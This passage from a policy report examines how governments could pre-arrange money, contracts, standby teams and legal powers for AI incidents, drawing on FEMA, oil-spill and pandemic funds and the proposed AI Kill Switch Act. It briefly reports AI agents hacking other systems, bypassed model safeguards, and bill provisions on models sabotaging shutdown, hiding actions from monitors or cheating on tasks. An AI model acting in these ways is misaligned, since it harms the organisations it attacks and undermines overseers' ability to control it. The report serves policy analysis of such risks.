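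Both results can be right, because voters can want preparedness but not reward it if they don't hear about it. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence of this in Project Impact, a FEMA programme that gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% higher in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain it. A politician who sets up a reserve for AI incidents therefore has reason to announce it, even if the trigger must stay secret.

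### Standing disaster funds

A legislature can decide on funding before a disaster by keeping a standing fund. The largest in the United States is FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. The White House requested $28.38 billion for it for 2027, most of FEMA's $32.76 billion request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. FEMA bases its estimate for major disasters on spending plans for past catastrophes, plus a ten-year average of the cost of less extreme disasters, which includes nothing for kinds of disaster FEMA has never paid for.

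The fund could still pay for an AI-caused disaster if the event qualified under the Stafford Act, so eligibility is a bigger problem than the fund's size. *When Cyber-Attacks Lead to Disasters, Does the Stafford Act Apply?*, an Infosecurity Magazine article written after the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, describes a disagreement about eligibility even for ordinary cyberattacks. A business group wanted Congress to add cyber events to the act, but Samantha Montano, who teaches emergency management, argued that the act already applied to every type of hazard. Participants in HHS's exercise had run into the same uncertainty over pandemics, which takes little to resolve in advance.

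Minnesota has used its standing disaster fund for cyberattacks. Hackers hit Winona County in January and April 2026, causing assessed damage of about $197,000 and $290,000. According to CBS News' *Governor Walz authorizes disaster assistance for Winona County* (2026), the state decided that both attacks qualified and will pay 75% of the costs, or about $365,000 in total. But the authorisation came only in December, so the county went months without the money. The governor did send 15 cybersecurity experts from the National Guard after the April attack.

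### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

Congress created a separate federal fund for cyber incidents in 2021 and provided $20 million a year for it from 2022 to 2026. After subtracting $50,000 a year for the department's inspector general, the total is $99.75 million. This money expires on 30 September 2028. The U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations* section allows further instalments until the same date, but Congress would have to appropriate them separately.

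The secretary of homeland security makes the fund available by declaring a significant incident, after consulting the National Cyber Director. The U.S. Code's *Declaration* (2021) section requires the secretary to find that the incident has happened or is about to happen, and that other available resources are unlikely to be enough. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

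The government has used little of the money, if any. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), which reproduces OMB's release documents, shows that the entire 2022, 2023 and 2024 instalments, almost $60 million in all, were still uncommitted going into the 2026 fiscal year. Perhaps no incident was large enough. But the law also lets the secretary use the fund before any declaration to sign standby contracts with incident responders, and the government had not used these three instalments for that either.

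At first, the fund also had money without a finished plan. In November 2022, OMB barred DHS from committing the 2023 instalment until five business days after it submitted a final document on how the fund would work, according to OpenOMB. The condition was sensible, but DHS could not have committed that money if an incident had occurred before it submitted the document. OMB released the 2026 instalment without this condition.

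The law does not single out AI incidents, so whether one qualifies depends on how it happens. The U.S. Code takes its definition of "incident" from federal information-security law, which covers events that endanger information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or that break the law or security policies. An intruder's tampering with an AI service easily meets this definition, and an AI agent's break-in to other organisations' systems probably does too. A faulty update to an AI model that its owner installed lawfully is much harder to fit under the definition, even if it does as much damage. In-Q-Tel found that 95% of reported AI incidents involved no attacker, which suggests that the definition could exclude many of them.

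An eligible incident would also have to cause demonstrable harm, for example to the economy, national security or public health. The permitted spending is mostly technical, such as analysing malware, hunting for intruders and protecting networks, although the director of CISA can approve grants. The invented county might therefore get help removing the intruder from its dispatch service but still have to argue for money to pay its ten call-takers.

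### Making the industry pay

Taxpayers supply the money in these public funds, but the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has relied mainly on a tax on oil, most recently nine cents a barrel. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The government can use the money for clean-up immediately, before it settles who caused the spill, and the company responsible remains liable. The U.S. Code's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund* section caps payments at $1.5 billion per incident.

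The fund is also less secure than its balance suggests. The tax lapsed from 1994 to 2006, and the IRS confirms that it expired again on 31 December 2025. The fund can draw on its balance for a while, and it has income from past disasters. Fines and penalties brought in $2.1 billion in the eight years after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, compared with $137 million in the eight years before, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report. BP, the company behind that spill, is due to pay another $76 million a year until 2031.

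A similar levy on AI companies would need a unit to tax, as the oil levy has the barrel. Lawmakers could tax computing power or revenue, but neither is as closely related to AI harm as oil is to oil spills. A small company that removes a model's safeguards might pay almost nothing and cause the largest claim. Still, the basic arrangement suits AI incidents well, because the public can get help immediately instead of waiting years for lawyers to settle who was at fault.

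### Tying money to a forecast or a plan

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) goes further by attaching money to specific actions. It pays for help before a predicted flood, drought or storm does its worst damage, which the UN calls anticipatory action. The UN's emergency relief coordinator first approves a request to develop a framework for a country. The senior UN official there then works with the government and aid organisations to agree on the forecast that will trigger the response, the activities and the money, according to CERF. It makes sense to negotiate these together because none is much use without the others.

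The UN's humanitarian office coordinated its first framework in Somalia in 2019, with an initial $15 million (CERF, 2025). CERF's *Climate Action Account* (2026) reports that the fund had committed $133.2 million to 24 climate frameworks in 20 countries by May 2026, and that it responded to climate disasters within a day on average in 2025. According to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action*, the fund committed $224 million in advance from 2020 to 2024 and paid out $109 million, just under half. These are the UN's own figures, but they fit the early payments in Bangladesh in 2020.

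African Risk Capacity (ARC) insures African governments against droughts and other climate disasters. According to its *Contingency Planning*, ARC requires a government to have an operations plan before joining the insurance pool and a final implementation plan before receiving a payout. Oxford Policy Management (2025) says the insurance's main selling point is speed, since it should pay out sooner than a humanitarian appeal could raise money. But ARC warns in *Contingency Planning Process* that a payout without contingency planning offers no economic gain over a traditional response.

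A 2013 study put the benefit of this approach at up to $1.90 for each dollar invested. *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) revised that study's assumptions to match how ARC operates, so the earlier number is best treated as a forecast. ARC depends heavily on its drought model. An evaluation from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, found significant reliability problems, partly because countries bought policies before anyone had adapted the model well enough to local conditions. The model improved over two or three years in all three countries the evaluators studied. An insurer of AI incidents would probably need a similar period to correct its model, with far less historical data to learn from.

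The World Bank's pandemic bonds had money ready but the wrong rule for releasing it. Investors received high interest and agreed to lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions. The annual premium on the riskier bonds was 11.5%. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that Germany, Japan and Australia gave about $205 million, which paid some of the interest, bought additional cover from two reinsurers, and funded a "cash window" for outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' strict conditions.

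One condition for payment was that 12 weeks had to pass after an outbreak began. COVID-19 met all the conditions on 17 April 2020, and poor countries had to wait until mid-May for the money. Investors had already received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). The Bretton Woods Project is a long-standing critic of the World Bank, but the bank did drop its plans for a second pandemic bond sale.

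GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* defends the bonds by noting that similar ones have worked for earthquakes in Peru and Mexico. Daniel Clarke, who co-wrote *Dull Disasters?*, also wanted the World Bank to improve the scheme instead of discarding it (*Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, 2020). The idea is probably sound, but instruments measure an earthquake within minutes, whereas officials may need weeks to count the cases in a pandemic. A bond for AI failures would also pay late if it had to wait weeks for a diagnosis.

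| Arrangement | Who pays | What releases the money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund | Federal taxpayers | The president's declaration under the Stafford Act | Depends on the declaration; eligibility of AI incidents unsettled |
| Minnesota's disaster fund | State taxpayers, with 25% from the county | A damage assessment and the governor's authorisation | 8 to 11 months for Winona County |
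| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Federal taxpayers | The homeland security secretary's declaration | First three instalments unspent by late 2025 |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Oil companies, through a tax and penalties | An oil spill that needs a federal response | Immediate access |
| CERF's anticipatory action | Donors, mainly governments | A forecast that reaches the agreed level | CERF reports one day on average for climate disasters |
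| African Risk Capacity | Governments and aid organisations that buy cover | The drought model's result and a final implementation plan | Faster than an appeal, if the plan is ready |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Donors, then investors | Several conditions, including a 12-week wait | About four and a half months for COVID-19 |

### A standby fund or an emergency loan

A reserve costs money every year, and a government that can borrow quickly may not need one. Suppose a state uses an AI service to process benefit claims, and a faulty update makes it reject valid ones. The state switches the service off and hires temporary staff to process claims by hand for 60 days. This costs $10 million however the state pays for it, so a comparison of reserves and borrowing can leave that sum out.

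If the state keeps $10 million in a standby fund, the money earns two percentage points less than the state pays on its debts, a loss of $200,000 a year. Keeping the staffing plan up to date costs another $100,000, which brings the annual cost to $300,000.

Without a fund, the state pays nothing in a year without an outage. After an outage, it has to wait for the legislature to approve an emergency loan, so staff start 15 days later than they would with a fund. Each day of delay costs $600,000 in emergency food and rent aid, late fees and overtime. The loan costs another $300,000 in fees and extra interest. Relying on a loan therefore adds $9.3 million to the cost of one outage.

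| Chance of an outage each year | Days the fund saves | Expected annual cost of relying on a loan | Annual cost of the fund | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | $465,000 | $300,000 | Fund |
| 2% | 15 | $186,000 | $300,000 | Loan |
| 5% | 5 | $165,000 | $300,000 | Loan |

With a 15-day delay, the fund is worth having if the state expects an outage at least once every 31 years or so. Nobody has enough data on AI failures to distinguish confidently between a 2% risk and a 5% risk, so the state's finance officials could reasonably disagree. They have more control over the delay. If the legislature agreed to meet within days of an outage, the state might not need the fund at all. A fund that took ten days to release its money would provide it only five days sooner than the loan and would no longer be worth its cost.

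A smaller fund is probably best. The state needs only $2.5 million to pay the temporary staff for the first 15 days, while the legislature arranges a loan for the rest. The smaller fund costs $150,000 a year, including the $100,000 for planning, and still avoids $9 million in delay costs, so it is worth having even if the chance of an outage is only 2%.

### Money for AI incidents in 2026

None of the funds described above is only for AI incidents. A budget line counts as money earmarked for AI-incident response only if it has an approved sum, a purpose that covers such incidents, and someone authorized to release the money during one. Budgets for AI safety research do not qualify. The UK AI Security Institute's testing may well prevent an incident, but its budget would not pay for temporary staff at a hospital whose AI scheduling system had failed.

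In the United States, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund comes closest to response money set aside in advance, but it has a gap for failures that involve no attacker. The White House's most recent measures are about staffing: CISA is to drop its limits on hiring and plans to take on 200 "mission-critical" staff, with at least 400 more expected later, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). This would help replace the third of its workforce that CISA has lost, and a response fund is not much use without staff. But the announcement did not include a reserve for incident response.

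It is unclear whether the American, British or EU authorities have set aside a separate sum for AI incidents in 2026. Money for them might instead be in a general contingency reserve or a ministry's emergency budget, where a search for "AI" would miss it. A legislator could learn more by asking the finance ministry which fund would pay after an AI-caused outage, who could release the money, and how many days it would take.

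### The case against earmarking

Money reserved for incidents can sit idle. Almost $60 million lay untouched in the cyber fund while CISA was losing useful staff. An unspent reserve is not necessarily wasted, just as fire insurance is not wasted in a year without a fire. But criticism is fair when the law allows officials to spend some of the money on preparation and they do not.

A more serious objection is that governments may reserve money for the wrong emergency. A fund only for AI incidents could release nothing until someone showed that AI had caused the damage, and often nobody knows the cause in the first weeks. If the invented state's benefits system stopped working, claimants would need their payments whether the cause was a faulty model, a hacker or a cut cable. Minnesota avoided much of this problem by paying for cyberattacks out of a general disaster fund. Governments would usually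 do better to follow that example and change the rules of existing funds to cover AI failures, with or without an attacker.

Pre-arranged money can also create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay. Minnesota leaves 25% of the bill with the county, which gives local officials a reason to protect their networks. This works less well for AI, because a county can do little about a defect in a vendor's model. The oil fund's rule that the responsible company remains liable is a better fit, if the vendor can afford to repay the fund and has not excluded this liability in its contract.

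## Contracts, stockpiles and standby teams

Money approved in advance can buy only what suppliers can deliver. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, HHS found a mask shortage that even a bigger budget would not have solved within weeks. An organisation that needs something in the first days of an emergency has to secure it beforehand. It can hold a stock, pay a producer to keep capacity free, or sign a contract that fixes prices and response times while the goods or staff stay with the supplier.

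The invented county uses two of these arrangements. It keeps its old ranking software installed as a stock, and its retainer with the staffing firm is a contract. A stock is the fastest to use, but the owner pays to store and replace it. A contract costs much less in a year without an incident, but the county depends on a firm it doesn't control. Reserved capacity suits goods that nobody can specify in advance, such as a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

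### How a secured resource decays

A stockpile can run down without anyone deciding to abandon it. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile, the US federal reserve of medical supplies, distributed a large share of its N95 masks. It had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later, which is partly why it was so short of masks in 2020. Replacing them required new money, and officials with a limited budget put other supplies first.

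Reserved capacity is harder to inspect, because an idle factory looks much the same whether or not it can do the work. HHS had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready to make pandemic vaccines, and called on it in 2020. In early 2021 the plant contaminated Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was also making. Production stopped for months, and millions of doses went to waste. The government had secured priority access to the plant, but the plant had little experience making vaccines on that scale.

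The county will probably have similar problems on a smaller scale. Within two years the old ranking software may not recognise new streets, and half of the trained call-takers may have left the staffing firm. The night drill would expose both problems, which a check of the files would miss because the retainer would still be valid.

### FEMA's advance contracts

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a 2006 law requiring FEMA to sign contracts for common disaster needs before a disaster. Three major hurricanes and the California wildfires severely tested this approach in 2017. *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that by May 2018 FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers had committed about $4.5 billion through advance contracts, or 56% of all the contract money they had committed to those disasters. The advance contracts covered needs including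 debris removal, temporary housing, food and water.

No AI exercise has led to arrangements on this scale. But the Hurricane Pam exercise was not enough to produce them either, and they came about only after a catastrophe and a law.

Some of FEMA's contracts failed when it needed them. In 2014 it signed contracts with three small businesses for tarpaulins to cover damaged roofs, and soon added a clause about delivering up to 150,000 within 96 hours in an emergency. But FEMA did not expect the firms to store tarpaulins for it, so they did not have to meet the deadline, and it used the contracts to refill its own warehouses. After the storms in 2017, FEMA signed two new contracts, and neither supplier delivered what it needed. FEMA recorded that the original firms had reached capacity, but it later ordered tarpaulins from one of them.

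The meal suppliers reached capacity after the first hurricane. After the third, FEMA had to relax its nutritional requirements and hold a new competition. Two of the same suppliers won, at different prices from those agreed in advance. A fixed price therefore protects the buyer only up to the quantity the supplier has to provide at that price.

Advance contracts can also expire before a replacement is ready. At least ten of the 72 that FEMA used in 2017 were "bridge" contracts, which are extensions or stopgaps to cover that period. One contract, for telephone and data lines at disaster sites, lapsed in June 2014, and FEMA did not put a bridge in place until January 2015. FEMA could not tell GAO why, because many staff had left and the records were inconsistent.

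FEMA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed every one as implemented. FEMA counted 106 advance contracts in 48 areas for the 2025 fiscal year. It has to replace these contracts as they expire. One for bottled water ran until 3 March 2026, with options for another year.

One closed recommendation was about encouraging states and local governments to sign their own contracts. But GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) found that FEMA's procurement trainers and regional offices were confused about who was responsible for encouraging them. Only six of the 16 states, local governments and tribes in its sample had advance contracts for clearing debris, though the sample was too small to represent the country. Officials who had contracts valued them mainly for speed. GAO reports that in one community, clearance began within 48 hours of the disaster.

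Placing the orders also takes staff. FEMA's workforce fell from 25,134 in the 2025 fiscal year to 20,968 on 18 April 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful federal spending. Part of the fall came in January 2026, when FEMA let the contracts of some of its temporary full-time response staff run out. GAO found no evidence that FEMA or its parent department had assessed how this would affect disaster response, Government Executive (2026) reported. In May officials offered the staff their jobs back. Some have probably returned, but those with useful skills may have found other work in the intervening four months.

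### The oil-spill contract rule

FEMA pays for its own standby contracts, but American law makes oil tanker owners arrange theirs. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a tanker owner needs a response plan before the ship may carry oil in American waters. The owner must secure the people and equipment for a worst-case spill "by contract or other approved means". Approved means include the owner's own equipment and active membership of a clean-up cooperative. The rules also set deadlines for the equipment to arrive, so listing a telephone number in the plan is not enough.

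The rule meets several of the six tests. A plan has to name a supplier and a response time, and an owner who lets the contract lapse risks losing the right to trade. A legislature could require something similar of companies that sell AI services to hospitals or emergency dispatchers. Before deploying a service, a vendor would have to show that it had a signed agreement with a team that could investigate a failure, and that the customer could keep working in the meantime.

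Applying the tanker approach to AI raises two difficulties. First, an inspector can look up a tanker's worst case, which is roughly the loss of its whole cargo in bad weather, but nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI model. Second, many ships can rely on the same clean-up company because they rarely spill oil at the same time, whereas a faulty update to an AI model can reach every customer on the same morning. If those customers had all named the same response team, each plan would look complete, but most would fail. A rule for AI would have to limit how many customers a team could serve, or make vendors pay for several teams.

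### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Laws and disasters created these arrangements, so the arrangements provide little evidence of what an exercise can achieve. Dark Winter, held in June 2001, is a better-known candidate for an exercise that led to funded preparations. Its players, many of them former senior officials, faced a simulated smallpox attack and ran short of vaccine. Later that year the US government ordered enough new smallpox vaccine to protect the whole population.

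In between, someone had posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The September 11 attacks had also just shown how much damage terrorists could do. These events explain the timing and size of the order much better than a two-day exercise does. The exercise might still explain why officials chose smallpox vaccine, since the letters contained anthrax. But the government had already ordered a smaller quantity of new smallpox vaccine in 2000, so some officials were worried about the disease before the exercise. Dark Winter probably helped people argue for the larger order, but it is poor evidence that an exercise can produce a stockpile by itself.

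### Sheltered Harbor

The financial industry offers a stronger example. In the Hamilton Series, banks and US government agencies rehearsed cyberattacks on the financial system. One exercise copied the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which hackers wiped the company's computers and its backups failed. Sony took 27 days to restore basic operations. Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025) says the participants concluded that a similar attack on even one financial institution could damage public confidence in the system. In response, banks, trade associations and clearing houses founded Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit that sets a shared standard for protected backups.

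A bank that follows the Sheltered Harbor standard copies its critical account data to a vault that is isolated from its network and that an intruder can't alter. It also chooses a separate platform for restoring the data. If its normal recovery plan is failing, the bank activates its Sheltered Harbor plan and gives customers access to their money while engineers rebuild everything else. Independent assessors can certify the vault and the Sheltered Harbor plan.

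More than 150 organisations, holding about 72% of American deposit accounts, take part in Sheltered Harbor. That figure probably overstates the protection, because organisations join before they fill a vault, test their plans and seek certification. Sheltered Harbor doesn't report the share of accounts at banks that have completed every step, or describe a bank that has had to use its vault in a real attack.

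Compliance Week also traces the standard to the Hamilton Series, but the Sony attack contributed too. The bankers could have learned about Sony from the news, but the exercise made them work out what the same attack would do to a bank, whose customers would need their money long before 27 days had passed. It also brought together the institutions that could pay for a remedy. Each had a reason to want the others protected, since a panic at one bank can spread.

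### GridEx and cyber mutual assistance

The order of events is clearer for the electricity industry. On 18 and 19 November 2015, more than 4,400 people from 364 organisations took part in GridEx III, a simulated cyber and physical attack on the North American grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the grid, ran the exercise. On the second day, 32 executives and senior officials held a six-hour tabletop. One gap they discussed, according to NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016), was that utilities had only a limited ability to analyse malicious software, although they lend each other repair crews after storms.

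*Next for the grid* (Behr, 2015) reported on 16 December that participants in the GridEx exercise wanted a mutual-assistance plan for cyberattacks. A week later, hackers cut off power to parts of Ukraine. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), through which utility chief executives work with the government, then set up a Cyber Mutual Assistance programme. The ESCC credits both destructive attacks overseas and exercises in North America with prompting it. Since participants had asked for the plan before the Ukrainian blackout, the exercise probably prompted it, and the blackout probably made it easier to recruit members. However, utilities had helped each other after storms for decades, and might have extended that help to cyberattacks without GridEx.

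The official report does not recommend a mutual-assistance programme, so someone who read only that report would have missed this result. Many of its recommendations are about running the next exercise. The report on that next exercise, GridEx IV, did urge the industry to keep promoting the programme, according to Daily Energy Insider. Informal decisions can matter more than the recommendations in an after-action report, at least when company leaders make the decisions.

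By April 2026 the programme had more than 190 members, which served over 85% of American electricity and gas customers, according to the ESCC. Each member signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator authorised to request or offer help. Joining is free, but the American Public Power Association (APPA) says that a utility receiving emergency help reimburses the costs of those providing it. Agreeing these terms early is useful because lawyers could otherwise spend the first day of an attack negotiating them.

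The programme arranges contacts and paperwork in advance, which is worth having, but it does not reserve any experts. Members choose whether to respond, and the ESCC describes the help as advisory and short-term. If attackers hit many utilities at once, each would have good reason to keep its experts for itself. The programme also fills only part of the gap identified in GridEx III. NERC expected the missing expertise to come from software suppliers, makers of control systems or the government, but the pool consists of utility staff.

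### What AI response plans ask for

Many of the proposals for AI-incident resources come from RAND's Robot Insurgency games, and government plans add others. Players wanted people who could quickly work out what an unfamiliar AI model was doing. Smith and colleagues note that the players were unsure what form this support should take. It could be a team inside the government or a fast partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the specialists.

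A partnership could be an ordinary retainer that sets the number of specialists, how many hours they have to start work, and what they may examine. A developer's staff know its model best, but they have a reason to blame the customer. A rival's staff have a reason to blame the developer, and the developer would hesitate to show them its secrets. A confidentiality agreement like the electricity industry's could partly address that hesitation, if companies sign it before an incident.

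Investigators also need logs, the records of what a model received and did. The players expected the government to depend on the owners of the affected networks for such information. A public buyer could require access to logs in its contract with a vendor. Officials in RAND's European exercises suggested a similar requirement for information about risks. The contract would also have to set how long the vendor keeps the logs, because the vendor may otherwise delete them before the investigators finish.

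In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to work with industry so that response teams' standards and equipment cover AI, and gave portable "fly-away kits" as an example. A useful kit would probably include storage for evidence and a computer that can run a copy of the suspect model offline. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide deck from May, describes NIST's first plans. One project will update guidance on cyberattacks against AI systems, and another will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, which CISA's playbook largely leaves out. The slides do not mention a kit that anyone has specified, priced or ordered.

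The table shows what existed by late 2026. "Unclear" means a government or company may have bought the resource without publicising it, which is quite possible for anything intelligence agencies or private security firms provide.

| Resource | What exists | Bought or contracted specifically for AI incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic teams | The electricity industry's voluntary pool of cyber experts | Unclear |
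| Portable response kits | An instruction to NIST and planned guidance | Unclear; no order in NIST's May plans |
| Access to developers' staff and logs | Voluntary sharing under CISA's playbook | Unclear |
| Offline backups | Sheltered Harbor's vaults for financial accounts | No, but usable whatever the cause; unclear for food and health care |
| Manual operation of infrastructure | Work by grid experts on running the network in a degraded state | Unclear |
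| Protective equipment | Britain's planned additions to its pandemic stocks | No, but usable whatever the cause; American purchases unclear |

Manual operation is harder to buy than the other items. RAND's players suggested building manual backups and shutdown switches physically into robots and other machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network. They noted that many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. After GridEx III and the Ukrainian attack, the electricity industry's ESCC asked experts to study how to run the grid by hand or on backup systems. NERC thought a simplified grid could provide basic service, though less reliably and at a higher cost. Such a plan depends on operators practising work without the software, because otherwise they will forget how to do it.

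Protective equipment and early warning help against any new virus, but protective equipment was not among the main needs in RAND's game about an AI-assisted virus. Shenk and colleagues highlight early warning, better intelligence and tracking the spread of dangerous capabilities. A warning would be of limited use to a nurse without a respirator, and what happened to the stockpile after 2009 suggests that a government should not assume it still has respirators.

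Most of the publicly visible resources were set up for other purposes. This is often sensible because, like general disaster funds, they can be used in many kinds of emergency. Specialists who can analyze an AI model's internals, and the right to see its logs, have fewer other uses, so someone has to justify them for AI incidents in particular. It is unclear whether any government has yet signed a contract for either.

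### When everyone calls at once

A retainer that seems ample may provide too few specialists when several customers need them at once. Suppose a state pays for five AI forensic teams, and a flaw in a popular AI agent causes six serious incidents at the start of each week for four weeks. Each incident occupies one team for ten days. The teams work every day and take cases in the order they arrive.

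The incidents create 60 team-days of work a week, and five teams can do 35. After four weeks, the teams have done 140 of the 240 team-days and started 15 cases, and nine organisations are still waiting. The last four will wait 19 days for a team, until day 40.

| Teams available | Days per incident | Organisations waiting after four weeks | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 19 days |
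| 3 | 10 | 15 | 49 days |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 3 days |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 days |

If the supplier has also promised two of the five teams to another client, the longest wait grows from less than three weeks to seven (second row). The state can guard against this by paying for exclusive use, or by asking the supplier how many other customers can call on the same people. FEMA unexpectedly had a similar problem with its meal suppliers in 2017.

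Nine teams would keep up, but the state would have to pay for four more, probably for years without needing them. It could get nearly the same result if it could cut each investigation from ten days to five. If teams spend half their time asking the developer for logs and waiting for a lawyer to approve the request, a contract clause that guarantees access within hours could make that cut and would be far cheaper than four more teams. The clause will not help much if the analysis itself takes ten days. The state could find out what slows the teams down by timing one on a practice case before it signs the retainer.

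## Who may order an emergency response, and on what trigger

A forensic team can examine a suspect model under contract, but only someone with legal authority can make the owner switch it off. Suppose an AI agent sold by an American company starts breaking into the control systems of water utilities. The government might need four separate powers: to declare an emergency, in order to release money or bring other laws into force; to compel the developer to hand over its logs; to order the developer to restrict the agent or shut it down; and to direct the utilities to disconnect their control systems and work the pumps by hand.

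An official with one of the powers needed for an emergency response often lacks the others. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, HHS led the pandemic response but could not assign tasks to other departments. A plan that names "the government" as the decision-maker therefore doesn't specify which official holds each power.

### Who holds each power now

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
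|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | The president; for a significant cyber incident, the homeland security secretary | Mainly member states; the Council's presidency can activate joint crisis coordination | The government, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
| Compel information | No federal duty specific to AI incidents; California requires reports | The Commission, from providers of general-purpose models | Sector regulators, from the firms they oversee |
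| Restrict or shut down a model | No dedicated power; the Commerce Department has used export controls | The Commission | No dedicated power; possibly emergency regulations |
| Direct infrastructure operators | Different departments for different sectors | National authorities | Sector regulators, or emergency regulations |

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, the main American plan for a large cyberattack, does not fill these gaps. Under it, the FBI pursues the attacker, CISA helps victims protect their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies intelligence, but each agency relies on the legal powers it already had. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and has not finished it. A finished version could settle who coordinates the response to an AI incident, which would save time early in the response, but only Congress could add a power to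 switch off a commercial model.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also works within existing powers. Besides the equipment for response teams, it asked for changes to federal agencies' cyber incident playbooks so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer. The change is sensible and inexpensive, although CISA itself had not replaced its chief AI officer by May 2026. The two NIST projects announced that month will produce guidance that companies can ignore. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force can coordinate departments, but he cannot give it power over companies unless a statute gives him that power.

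Without a dedicated emergency power, officials use the closest existing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

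The episode shows that the US government can already take a model off the market within days. But it did so with an export rule, which was written for another purpose. Such rules divide people by nationality, which had little to do with the problem. The worry was about one kind of misuse, and an order to disable the model's hacking abilities might have addressed it without affecting other customers.

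Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

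These powers suit a slow emergency better than a fast one. Under the Act, the Commission is expected to evaluate a model before demanding measures against a systemic risk, and an evaluation takes time. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission cannot order a water company to disconnect an AI agent, because national authorities supervise infrastructure under a separate cybersecurity law.

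Britain's emergency law is much broader and was not written with AI in mind. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off energy, water, money or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, so ministers could presumably order a British data centre to stop running a model. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they last for 30 days at most. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19, so nobody has practical experience of it. The power would do little about a model on American servers, beyond blocking access from Britain.

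China's regulators can already order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the authorities are extending the country's four phases of emergency management (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI. It proposes filling in the first two with if-then commitments like those in AI companies' safety frameworks. That would give China's plan triggers, which emergency plans often lack, though Anthropic found such triggers very hard to measure. The proposal offers less for the response phase, when someone has to give the order.

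### Four American proposals

American lawmakers proposed several new powers in 2026, largely because an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face while being tested that July. The proposals differ most in who would decide to use the powers and how serious an incident would have to be first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, or shut the model down completely. After an incident, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order a company, through CISA, to take proportionate action. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would have no direct access to its servers. CISA would then check compliance,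 inspecting the site if necessary.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which announced the bill, describes a power over AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself requires the secretary to find that an incident has already occurred, but some of the incidents it lists involve no harm. These include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the last could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task to get a better score. The bill would have to rely on its requirement that orders be proportionate to prevent absurd results.

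The Kill Switch Act also leaves some incidents and companies uncovered. An incident during structured testing does not count, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might therefore not cover an incident like the one that inspired it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, a model released this spring would not be covered until next year, however popular it became. CISA could close some of these gaps, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology.

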